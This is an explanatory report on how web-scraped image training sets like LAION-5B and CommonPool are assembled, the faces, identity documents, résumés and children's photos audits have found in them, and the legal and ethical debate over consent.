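# Removing faces and other sensitive content from AI training images: privacy, consent and compliance across countries

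## How is an image training set made, and whose rights are involved?

An AI model that recognises, describes or generates pictures learns from a collection of examples called a training set. Each example is usually a photograph with text attached. The largest sets hold billions of examples, mostly gathered by web scraping, which is the automatic copying of website content in bulk. Many of the photographs show people who were not asked for permission. To comply with privacy laws, the organisations that assemble training sets (curators) and those that train models on them (developers) search for faces, identity documents, pictures of children and other sensitive content, and blur or delete it.

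Training sets with hundreds of millions of images are fairly new. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reports that ImageNet, the best-known training set of the 2010s, had 1.2 million pictures. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that links images to text, on 400 million image-text pairs, and the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from about two billion. People can't check that many pictures by hand, so software does nearly all of the checking.

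Companies often keep their training sets secret, so outsiders know most about the public ones. Researchers have closely examined two of these. The German non-profit association LAION released LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion image-text pairs, in 2022. Gadre and colleagues released its successor, DataComp CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs, a year later. Both teams meant their sets for research, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) advised against using that set in deployed products without careful study of the resulting models. Companies still used parts of LAION-5B to train models including Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025). How closely the private sets behind newer models resemble these two is unclear. Some private sets also include images that don't come from websites.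 OpenAI trains on images that people upload to its chatbot, normally after anonymising them, according to *Bilder von ChatGPT-Nutzern landen im Internet* (2026), a report on the investor site FinanzNachrichten.

### From upload to training

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a guest dancing at a wedding and puts it in an online portfolio. The example is hypothetical, but LAION and the DataComp team took the steps described below.

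The portfolio page gives the picture its own web address. The photographer also fills in the alt-text, a description in the page's code that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors and that appears if the picture fails to load. Here the description gives the guest's name, the venue and the month. The file may also contain Exif tags, which are data the camera writes into it, such as the time, the camera owner's name and sometimes the exact coordinates.

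At some point the page is visited by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008. It publishes a snapshot roughly once a month, and each covered about three billion pages at the time LAION used them. The snapshot's metadata lists the address and alt-text of the pictures on a page. Curators extract these pairs and use the alt-text as a caption. Gadre and colleagues did this for every snapshot from 2014 to 2022 and had about 88 billion pairs after removing duplicates.

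So far the curators have only text. Next they download the pictures, which gives them a copy of the guest's face. Downloading is cheap, even at this scale. Schuhmann and colleagues ran about 300 small rented machines in parallel, each processing 10,000 addresses in 10 to 15 minutes. The DataComp team tried about 40 billion addresses and retrieved 16.8 billion pictures.

The next step is filtering. LAION removed very small images and captions of fewer than five characters, then scored the remaining pairs with CLIP. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another. The cosine similarity of the two lists (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they have nothing in common) measures how well the caption fits the picture. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. That removed around 90 per cent of 50 billion pairs and left just under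 six billion. A photograph captioned "IMG_2043" would probably have been removed, while the carefully described wedding picture was more likely to stay. The test does not penalise a caption for naming the guest.

CommonPool's curators left that kind of quality filtering to later users, since they built the pool for a competition in filtering. They did discard pairs whose text or image their software flagged as obscene, threatening or sexually explicit, about 19 per cent of the total. LAION took the opposite course with such material. It tried to remove illegal content but only tagged the rest, 3 per cent of images by its detector, and left the choice to the user. (The two percentages do not compare well, because DataComp's includes captions.)

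Deduplication, the removal of repeated items, protects privacy less than its name might suggest, because it can miss copies of the same photo. DataComp merged pairs with identical addresses and captions. It also removed images that closely resembled those it would later use to test models, about 3 per cent, so that models would not be tested on images they had trained on. It then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the 13.1 billion left. If the wedding venue reposted the photo of the dancing guest on its own site, the copy would have a different address, and neither the merging nor the test-image check would catch it.

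Finally, CommonPool's curators ran face detection software on the pictures. The software drew a rectangle around each face it found, and the curators stored the coordinates so the faces could be blurred later.

### Tables of addresses

Neither team published the pictures. LAION-5B and CommonPool are tables in which each row has an image's web address, its caption and other data, such as its size and similarity score. CommonPool's rows also include the face rectangles and a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that lets users check that the picture at the address has not changed. Many other public sets take the same form. To train on one, a developer runs a script that downloads every picture from its address, so each user repeats the scraping.

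CommonPool's script blurs faces by default, but it does so on the developer's own machine, after the clear picture has arrived. Hong and colleagues point out that a user can switch the blurring off, or use the rectangles that mark the faces to extract them.

Taking a picture off the web only partly removes it from a training set. If the photographer takes the wedding picture down, later downloads of it fail, but copies that developers already have remain, as does the picture's row in the table, including the caption. Hong and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool entries in April 2025. All the addresses had worked two years earlier, but 21.4 per cent no longer returned a picture, although the captions were still in the table.

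Nobody knows how many copies of the pictures exist. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts CommonPool, had counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp sets when Hong and colleagues wrote. Some users will have downloaded the table, or one of its smaller versions, and never fetched the images, so the figure suggests wide circulation but is not a count of image collections.

### What the models learn

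Once the developer has stored the pictures, it can use them to train several kinds of model. One kind, a classifier, sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. People label the examples ("dog", "lorry"), and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels.

CLIP-type models don't need such labels. The developer trains two networks together, one for images and one for text, so that the numbers for a picture are close to those for its own caption and far from those for other captions. The trained model can then judge whether "a photo of a wedding" fits a picture, even if nobody gave it a "wedding" category.

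An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns to restore pictures that the training software has covered with random noise, using the caption as a hint. Given pure noise and a new caption, it produces a new picture. These models do not store their training photographs as ordinary files, but they can retain particular examples closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators returned near-copies of training pictures.

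### The people and organisations along the way

Quite a few parties stand between the guest and the finished model. The table adapts Hong and colleagues' list of them, using the wedding picture as the example.

| Party | In the example | What they hold or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The guest | Privacy and data protection rights |
| Copyright holder | Usually the photographer | Permission to copy the photograph |
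| Uploader | The photographer, an assistant or an agency | Whether to publish, and with what caption |
| Website | The portfolio service | Terms of use, and which crawlers to block |
| Crawler | Common Crawl | Which pages go into the archive |
| Curator | LAION or the DataComp team | What to keep, drop, tag or mark for blurring |
| Distributor | Hugging Face, for CommonPool | Whether the table stays online |
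| Developer | Anyone who downloads and trains | Whether to blur, what to train, what to release |

One person can fill several of these roles. Someone who posts a selfie is the data subject, copyright holder and uploader, and perhaps people have this case in mind when they argue that whoever puts a picture online has accepted the consequences. In the wedding example, the guest is only the data subject. The guest did not take the picture, upload it or write the caption, may not know that the portfolio exists, and, unlike the couple, has no contract with the photographer.

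So the photographer's permission and the guest's consent are separate. Copyright protects the picture as a work, and its holder can license it to a stock agency, a developer or everyone. Such a licence determines who may copy the photograph, but it cannot give away the guest's rights over their personal information, because the photographer never had those rights. Likewise, a guest who is happy to appear in a training set cannot authorise anyone to copy the photographer's work.

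In a German lawsuit over the LAION-5B dataset, a photographer sued the association behind it for unauthorised copying. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English text of the court's announcement, sets out the facts. In the second half of 2021, the association downloaded a preview of the photographer's picture from a stock photo agency's site, whose terms prohibited access by bots. It did so to check the image against its description, then recorded the image's address and description in the dataset's table. Hamburg's higher regional court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, ruled for the association in December 2025 (*KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). German copyright law permits copying for automated analysis unless the rights holder objects in machine-readable form, and the court found that the agency's prohibition did not meet that standard.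 It also accepted that building the dataset was scientific research. The photographer appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

The case is about a photographer's control over copies, whatever the court decides. The Hamburg judges would have treated the agency's objection as the photographer's own if it had been in the right form. A person in the picture has no agency to object for them, and the copyright provisions at issue give that person no say in the copying.

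Data subjects who find themselves in a set can also have trouble working out whom to ask for removal. Hong and colleagues describe someone who discovered their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of LAION's curators replied that the website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". This was accurate about the table, but it left the person to contact the website, with no way of reaching the developers who had already downloaded the file.

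### Personal data, biometric data and sensitive content

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A recognisable face qualifies even without a name, and so does a caption that names someone whose face isn't shown. This applies even if the photograph was already public. Laws elsewhere use different terms and definitions, and those in California and Oregon, for instance, exclude some publicly available information.

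Special category data is personal data that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as data revealing health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. Biometric data also counts when someone uses it to identify a person. Children's data is not a special category, but other rules give children extra protection.

Biometric data means measurements of the body, such as the geometry of a face, that can be used to identify someone. People disagree about whether an ordinary photograph counts. Hong and colleagues call every unblurred face in CommonPool biometric data. Under the narrower definition in the GDPR's recitals, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow a person to be uniquely identified. On that reading, the wedding picture is personal data from the start and becomes biometric data if somebody runs face recognition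 on it.

Face recognition identifies the person in a picture by comparing their face with known faces. Face detection only finds where a face is. The blurring software in CommonPool uses detection and does not identify the guest. Blurring is a form of obfuscation, which means altering part of an image so that nobody can read it. Anonymisation is a stricter standard, because it requires that nobody in the data be identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used. If the guest's face is blurred but the caption is unchanged, the caption still gives the guest's name, the place and the date.

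"Sensitive content" is broader than any of these legal terms. It includes faces and vehicle number plates, which can identify a person, and identity documents such as passports and driving licences, which are also useful to fraudsters. It also includes medical images, nudity and pictures of children, as well as captions, Exif tags and legible words in the picture when these name people or reveal where they are. Images of child sexual abuse differ from the rest because possessing them is a crime in many countries, whatever the purpose. LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023 after a researcher found such material through its links, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

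## What personal and sensitive material do such sets contain?

The most detailed evidence on a public image set comes from Hong and colleagues, who audited DataComp CommonPool two years after its release. They found payment cards, passports, résumés, named children and the exact coordinates where people had taken photographs. Research on LAION-5B has been narrower, mostly concerning children.

### How the audit worked

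The audit covered 12.8 million randomly chosen samples, or 0.1 per cent of CommonPool. Each sample is one row of the table plus the picture it links to. Hong and colleagues tried to download these samples with the curators' script on its default settings, and got roughly 10 million pictures from the links that still worked.

That is still too many to inspect by hand, so they used software to narrow the search. They first ran optical character recognition, which extracts text from pictures, on every image. Then they ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for names and for patterns such as card numbers, on the captions and extracted text. They also searched for keywords such as "credit card". Finally, they inspected flagged samples by hand and counted only the documents they confirmed.

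The last step matters because Presidio makes many mistakes. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and government identity numbers in about 4,100, but many of these were false alarms, including random strings of digits. Even a correct match may not be very private information. About 113,000 samples mentioned someone on a list of 48,000 well-known living people, and Donald Trump appeared more than twice as often as anyone else.

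### Identity documents and résumés

The confirmed finds include pictures of credit cards with the holder's full name and security code, US driving licences, Social Security numbers and passports from various countries. They also include birth certificates, mainly of celebrities, whose certificates US states often make public. Some samples showed fake documents, with captions about how to buy or generate card numbers. Hong and colleagues give no total for the identity documents in CommonPool.

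It is often impossible to tell how such a document got online. Many were on image-hosting sites, where a leaked passport looks the same as one its owner posted. In one case the researchers traced a military document containing a person's Social Security number to a social media account in that person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not necessarily have removed the document from the set.

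The researchers counted résumés, a term they also use for cover letters. They searched the extracted text for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,770 samples, of which they could download 3,634. After they discarded everything that was illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, 805 remained. To check whether the people existed, they looked for a LinkedIn profile, or sometimes a Facebook page or news article, with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a middle name, job title or graduation year. They found a match for 168 of the 805.

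Most of the 168 résumés contained contact details. A physical address appeared in 112, and 11 of those explicitly gave a home address. Some people included a photo, date of birth, religion, disability, criminal record or passport number. Others included information about someone else, such as a referee's phone number, a father's name or their children's birth dates. India and the United States were the most common countries, and a substantial number of résumés came from the European Union.

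Many of these people presumably wanted employers to see their résumés, and some had uploaded them from a LinkedIn account in their own name. But most of the copies in CommonPool came from image and document-sharing services. Bing and Pinterest supplied 107 of the 168, and 20 of the résumés appeared on more than one such site.

### From the sample to the whole set

The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool and contains 168 résumés, so the whole set contains an estimated 168,000. The count would vary somewhat between random samples. For rare items like these, it typically varies by about its square root, here 13. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends roughly twice that in each direction, from 143 to 193 résumés in the sample, or 143,000 to 193,000 in CommonPool.

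Hong and colleagues report a wider range, 136,000 to 200,000, because they applied the Bonferroni correction. This standard adjustment widens every interval because making several estimates from the same data raises the chance that at least one is wrong.

This range accounts only for sampling error. It leaves out résumés that the search missed, which is why the researchers treat their figure as a lower bound. Their text analysis focused on English, and text recognition fails on some blurry or low-quality pictures. The count also excludes people without a public profile, because the researchers looked for matches online. Multiplying by 1,000 also assumes that none of the pictures that had gone offline contained a résumé. Multiplying all 805 documents by 1,000 would give about 805,000, though some of those may describe invented people. The number of real people's résumés could easily be above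 200,000.

### Captions and camera data

Captions can reveal more about a person than the image does. Hong and colleagues searched captions for full names alongside words for religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and confirmed 142 samples that disclosed at least one of these traits about a named person. Of these, 81 gave the person's race or ethnicity, 42 their religion and 22 their sexual orientation, with a few samples counted twice. All but three of the 142 samples showed a face.

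Many of the 142 samples are about public figures, with phrases such as "first African American president", or about religious leaders whose faith is part of their job. But one named a high school student at a queer event. The picture came from a news article for which the student had given an interview and supplied the photo. The researchers describe this search as an initial exploration, and it relied on a short list of English keywords, so 142 is a poor basis for estimating how common such captions are.

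The Exif tags in the image files were a larger source of location data. CommonPool's download script extracts these tags and stores them with each picture. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location tag, but the script had garbled the contents, so the researchers extracted the tags again for 5,000 of them. Of those, 28.6 per cent contained a precise latitude and longitude. About 6 per cent of the pictures with precise coordinates also had somebody's full name in the tags.

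If those 5,000 are typical, a rough extrapolation from the audit's percentages gives about 29,000 pictures with exact coordinates in the sample and about 29 million in the whole of CommonPool. About 1.7 million would also have a name. The name is usually that of the camera's owner or the photographer, who may not be in the picture. But if the photo was taken at that person's home, the name and coordinates together show where they live.

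### Children

Hong and colleagues found children's birth certificates, a child's passport, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and medical condition. These often came from news articles or blogs, and a parent may well have agreed to their publication there.

The researchers had difficulty counting children. They first tried websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as safe for kids, but the nearly 13,000 samples from these sites were mostly toys and cartoons, and about a third came from a forum for radio-controlled models. They then turned to 52 sites belonging to certification schemes under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, which covers children under 13. Those sites accounted for 315 samples, 14 of which showed a child's face.

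From the 315 samples, the researchers estimate that CommonPool contains between 272,000 and 358,000 samples from these sites. Only about one in 22 of the 315 showed a child's face, so this range is not a count of children. Scaling up that share gives roughly 14,000 such samples, but this figure is very approximate because it is based on so few cases. It also leaves out family blogs, school websites and photo-sharing services, where most pictures of children probably are. The researchers found other children while checking CommonPool's blurring software, which had missed their faces.

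In June 2024, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children from at least 10 states in LAION-5B. One shows a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers, and its caption and embedded data gave both girls' names and the precise location of the hospital. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photos, of children from all of Australia's states and territories. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool in Perth, information that did not appear to exist anywhere else online.

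Some of the Australian photos had never been very public. One came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video was "unlisted", a setting its creator had chosen that keeps videos out of YouTube's search results. Schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded other pictures. Captions identified some children as members of particular First Nations peoples, many of whom restrict reproducing photos of the dead during mourning.

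Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries in LAION-5B, less than 0.0001 per cent of the set, and considers its count of photos of Brazilian children a serious underestimate. That is surely right, but the count can't be scaled up as the CommonPool figures can. Doing so would put about 170 million such photos in the set, which is hard to believe and suggests that the entries were not selected at random. The findings are good evidence that LAION-5B contained photos of identifiable children, but weak evidence of how many.

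LAION confirmed that the photos were in the dataset, promised to remove them, and urged the families to take them off the public web. By September 2024 the totals had risen to 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024). Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the photos it had reported to LAION were gone from the new version of the dataset.

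### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION was already revising the dataset because of a more serious discovery. In December 2023, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel compared fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find further candidates. 404 Media reported a total of 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* lists mainstream social media and popular adult video sites among the sources.

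LAION's original filters had missed these images. For the re-release, it obtained about 16 million fingerprints from the child protection organisations Internet Watch Foundation, in Britain, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. LAION (2024) reported that 2,236 links matched, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and that it removed them without opening any. It also removed the links that Human Rights Watch had sent, 399 by LAION's count, and said it could confirm private information in only some of them. The cleaned set, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion pairs.

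LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then, and says the figure refutes claims that there were many thousands. This is reasonable for images that the two organisations knew about in July 2024, but the total can't be determined this way because unreported abuse images aren't on any list. Thiel had found new candidates that outside parties then verified, so LAION-5B did contain images missing from the existing lists.

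### Undisclosed training sets

Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool, because companies often keep their training data secret. However, a few people asking for technical help on CommonPool's code page mentioned that they were downloading it for a company.

In a rare disclosure about a private collection, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items of child sexual abuse material in 2025, all from data it had gathered to improve its AI models, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon said it removed them before training. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society counted 380,000 reports in the first half of the year and notes that all were matches to known images of real victims, none of them AI-generated. Amazon would say only that the data came from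 external sources, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

The number is far larger than the one for LAION-5B, but that doesn't mean Amazon's data was that much worse. Amazon hasn't said how much data it scanned, and the same image may account for many reports. A company that scans carefully and reports what it finds will also look worse than one that doesn't check.

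For most other commercial models, outsiders can't tell how many faces, documents or children the training data includes, or what the developer removed. A company scraping the same web probably starts with much the same material as CommonPool. Its training set may end up with less sensitive material if it filters more thoroughly or uses licensed pictures, or with more if it adds private uploads that no public crawler could reach.

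An abuse survivor, Jane Doe 1, alleges in a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI trained its chatbot Grok on real abuse images, as CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* reports. She reasons partly that Grok's terms treat anything posted on the social network X as training material, so abuse images posted there were probably included. She sued in a federal court in California on 26 August 2026, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). Images of her abuse have circulated online for nearly two decades, and she also alleges that Grok produced new ones of her. The suit is a proposed class action on behalf of thousands of victims. Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had responded to reporters' requests for comment when the two articles appeared.

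The training claim is an allegation, and the reported evidence for it is indirect. Terms that allow xAI to train on a post don't show that it trained on a particular image, or that its filters failed to exclude that image. New pictures of the plaintiff don't prove the claim either, because Grok can alter a photograph supplied by a user even if its training data included no images of that person.

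In a separate class action against xAI, the plaintiffs have added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They allege that it too trained its models on abuse images, according to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser. More public evidence is available to test that claim, since Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B. Grok's training data is not public, so the plaintiffs in the August case will probably need a court order to find out what it contains.

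## Did the people in the photographs consent?

The curators of LAION-5B and CommonPool did not ask the people in the pictures for permission. Usually, though, a photographer had chosen an open licence, an account holder had accepted a website's terms, or a parent had signed a school's photo form. People who defend the use of such pictures often cite one of these agreements.

### What consent requires

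The GDPR sets one of the strictest standards for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person in the photograph must know who will use it and for what purpose, and agreeing to one purpose does not cover an unrelated one. They must be able to refuse without negative consequences and to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. They must also express consent by a statement or a clear action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count.

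A training set can be legal even if the people in it did not consent. European law allows some uses of personal data on other grounds, chiefly legitimate interest, and several US laws exempt much publicly available data.

### Posting a photograph in public

People come closest to consenting when they publicly post pictures of themselves. They chose to publish the pictures and knew that strangers could see them. But few people who posted holiday photos in 2015 had heard of training sets, so most can hardly have agreed to be in one. They also couldn't stop strangers from copying a picture without hiding it from the public altogether.

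Other people in the picture, like the wedding guest, have agreed to even less, because the decision to publish wasn't theirs.

### Accepting a platform's terms

Social networks and dating sites make users accept terms before joining. These terms can mention AI training, but in the best-documented case the company had promised users something quite different.

In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a US company that sells face recognition, wrote to a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid that it "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai user photos and demographic data, and Clarifai trained face recognition models on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

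According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, OkCupid shared nearly three million photos, along with location and other information. OkCupid's privacy policy listed the kinds of company that might receive personal data, such as service providers and business partners, and promised to tell users and let them opt out before sharing data with anyone else. The FTC's announcement does not name Clarifai, but the FTC alleges that the recipient belonged to none of the listed groups, and that OkCupid did not tell users about the transfer or set contractual limits on how the recipient could use the data. It also alleges that OkCupid and its parent, Match, spent years concealing the transfer.

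The FTC opened its investigation after a 2019 *New York Times* article. It announced a settlement on 30 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The settlement permanently bars Match Group and OkCupid from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. They did not admit wrongdoing, according to PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026), and they paid no fine, because the FTC has no power to impose one for violations of this kind.

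The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything. The company certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted every model trained on them. Reuters reported that Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use. The deletion came about twelve years after the transfer, and users could not have known about the transfer, or objected to it, until the 2019 article.

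OkCupid's users clearly did not consent, since the company broke its own promise. It is harder to say what users have agreed to when the terms do permit training. Eight of the ten most popular social media platforms switch AI training on by default, according to a Surfshark count reported in *Muse highlights privacy, copyright issues in AI training* (Davison, 2026). Surfshark sells privacy software, so it has an interest in the result. Users of these platforms had a chance to read about training in the terms, but many won't have done so. Refusing the terms also means losing touch with people who use the platform, so the choice is not entirely free. And account holders can't accept the terms on behalf of friends who appear in their pictures.

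### A Creative Commons licence

Creative Commons is a non-profit that publishes free standard licences. A photographer who attaches one to a picture lets anyone reuse it on certain conditions, such as naming the photographer. Many users of the photo-sharing site Flickr did this, and in 2014 about 100 million of their pictures went into a research collection called YFCC100M, according to Harvey's *Creative Commons Biometrics*.

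In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of nearly a million photographs from Flickr with measurements of the faces in them. Existing face datasets consisted overwhelmingly of light-skinned people and men, and IBM wanted to help researchers build systems that worked equally well for everyone. In March, NBC News reported that the photographs had been "scraped without consent".

The health lawyer David Harlow objected in *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019) that the pictures had been licensed, not scraped. *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data* (2019), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, went further, arguing that US copyright law would have let IBM use them even without a licence. Both may be right about copyright, but the licences came from the photographers, and the people shown "didn't consent to anything", as Axios' *IBM trained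 facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) put it. Many of the photographers hadn't imagined this use either.

Creative Commons took much the same view of its own licences. The day after the NBC story, its chief executive wrote in a statement, *Use and Fair Use*, that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". The organisation has since explained that a licence to reuse a photo does not include permission to use the likenesses of the people in it.

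Even photographers control less than the licences suggest. Some licences forbid commercial use, but according to a Creative Commons primer on AI training, developers have to respect that condition only where copyright law requires permission, so it has no force where an exception covers the copying. In its *CC License Guidance* of September 2026, Creative Commons therefore cautions creators that a stricter licence may deter human users without keeping AI developers away.

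IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but people first had to find out that they were in the set. NBC built a tool that searched the set by Flickr username. According to CBS News, a photographer named West used it and discovered that IBM had taken her picture of a school friend's family, and she then had to email IBM to get it removed. The family would have needed West's username to find the picture with the tool.

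Illinois residents whose pictures were in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset sued IBM and four companies alleged to have used it under the state's biometric data law. Google eventually settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. The cases against IBM and the face recognition firm FaceFirst ended by agreement, and Microsoft and Amazon won, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. The judges ruled for Microsoft and Amazon mainly because the events had not taken place primarily in Illinois, so they did not have to decide whether a photographer's open licence could stand in for the subject's consent.

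### Silence after an opt-out notice

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a new picture. The setting that allowed this was on by default, MacRumors reported. Meta did not notify people when somebody used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). It excluded private accounts and users under 18, according to a spokesperson's statement in FOX 5 New York's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026).

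Meta pointed to safeguards against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. The talent agency CAA replied that nobody's likeness should be used without "clear, documented consent", and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. On 10 July Meta withdrew its AI image feature, saying it had "missed the mark", according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

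Account holders who never saw the setting had not agreed to anything, and three days was little time to find it. People who appeared in someone else's posts had no setting to change. These people presumably included small children in their parents' public pictures, since the age limit applied only to users.

The Instagram feature involved generation rather than training. It gave a finished model somebody's photograph to work from, and the model need not have been trained on any photos of that person. In training, the photograph helps to shape the model itself, and the person may never appear in anything the model produces. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes a scandal that also involved generation, in which users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images from ordinary photos posted online.

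Consent to one use therefore doesn't imply consent to the other. Somebody might accept being one of a billion training examples but object strongly to a stranger putting them in a new scene, or the reverse. A company can stop this kind of generation by switching off a feature, as Meta did, but that doesn't affect photographs already used in training.

People whose photographs are scraped from the web often receive no notice. They can search some public sets and ask for removal, but Hong and colleagues doubt that this amounts to meaningful consent, because people must first suspect that they are included. Website owners can object on their users' behalf with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid. Many sites began restricting AI crawlers only in 2023, after the last snapshot used to build CommonPool was taken. When Hong and colleagues wrote, CommonPool's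 download script still ignored these site-wide instructions, though it followed tags on individual images.

### Permission from a parent or a school

A parent can consent for a young child, so the main question with family and school pictures is what the parent agreed to. A school's photo form typically covers newsletters, the school's website, its social media pages and similar uses. A parent who signs it has accepted that other families, and perhaps strangers, will see the picture. The school can't extend that permission to a developer, because the parents never gave it that power. This probably applies to many of the school photos that Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B, though nobody has published the forms for those photos.

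Parents who post the pictures themselves can be just as surprised to learn how they are used. MegaFace, another face recognition set made from openly licensed Flickr pictures, contained nearly four million photos of 672,000 people. Some Flickr users learned from reporters that their children were in the set, according to *Public Access, Private Faces*. Even if a parent understood and agreed, the child may disagree at eighteen, when the photograph could already be in many copies of the set.

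### Is consent needed for public photographs?

Those who think developers don't need to ask for consent can point to practices people already accept. Anyone who publishes a picture knows that others may save it, and search engines have copied and indexed photographs for decades without asking the people in them. Creative Commons has reservations about IBM, but it says the use of public data has led to more innovation and creativity.

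They can also argue that asking is impossible. CommonPool has 12.8 billion entries, and most pictures come with no contact details for the people in them. A curator would have to identify the wedding guest before asking, perhaps by running face recognition on every picture in the set, which would invade people's privacy far more than training does.

Finally, training extracts general patterns, so a model trained on a million wedding pictures learns what weddings look like and would be practically the same without one guest's picture. On this view, the guest loses nothing that privacy is supposed to protect.

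The argument about patterns is a good one for most pictures in most models, but it fails for pictures that a model memorises. It also doesn't apply to the training set, where anyone who downloads the pictures can see the faces and read the names. It is less reassuring for face recognition models, too. These models don't need to retain the faces they were trained on, but they learned from those faces how to tell other people apart, and some of the people pictured would refuse to help with that. The impossibility of asking everyone may be a reason to excuse developers from asking, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed.

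The best-known argument on the other side comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who developed the idea of contextual integrity in the early 2000s. Nissenbaum rejects a simple division between public and private information, arguing that information always passes between people in some setting, and that each setting has norms about who may receive what and on what conditions. Patients, for example, expect their doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist, but not with their employer. Sharing information in a way that violates those norms breaches privacy, even if the information was never secret.

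Applying this to a photograph means asking who is shown, who shares it, who receives it, what it reveals and on what understanding it is shared. OkCupid's users showed their faces to possible partners to get a date. When Clarifai received the same pictures to build a face recognition product, the recipient and the understanding had both changed, so users might object even if the photographs were not confidential.

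This argument is stronger because CommonPool's web snapshots end in 2022, the year image generators first reached a wide public. Most of the people who uploaded its pictures could not have anticipated such models. They could have known that researchers were already training image recognition models on web photographs, but hardly anyone outside the field did. The argument is weaker for pictures that people post now, when AI training is common knowledge.

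Contextual integrity doesn't always require consent, however. Nissenbaum allows that a new use can break an existing norm and still be justified if it better serves important values or the purposes of the setting. IBM could have argued that fairer face recognition was such a value. People also disagree about what the norms of an open website are, and the theory has no formula for settling that. There is a strong case under the theory against using dating profiles or captioned pictures of children. For a passer-by in the background of a street scene, the first side seems to have the stronger argument.

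### What it takes to ask

Some researchers, including Sony's AI research division, have asked everyone in their photographs for consent. Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Its makers meant it for testing whether existing models work equally well for different groups, and did not train any models on it. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets of people, only four of which mentioned getting consent. One of the four, Dollar Street, explained how it had obtained consent but had not given AI development as a purpose.

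Sony's team hired data vendors, who recruited adults online. Everybody in a picture had to sign a consent form, including anyone who appeared beside the person submitting it. The form explained how the team would use and disclose the pictures, including biometric and other sensitive data, and what rights people had. Because the form was in English, participants first had to answer at least two of three language questions correctly. The team told vendors not to pay people for recruiting others and to give only general technical help with signing up, so that nobody would feel pressured to consent.

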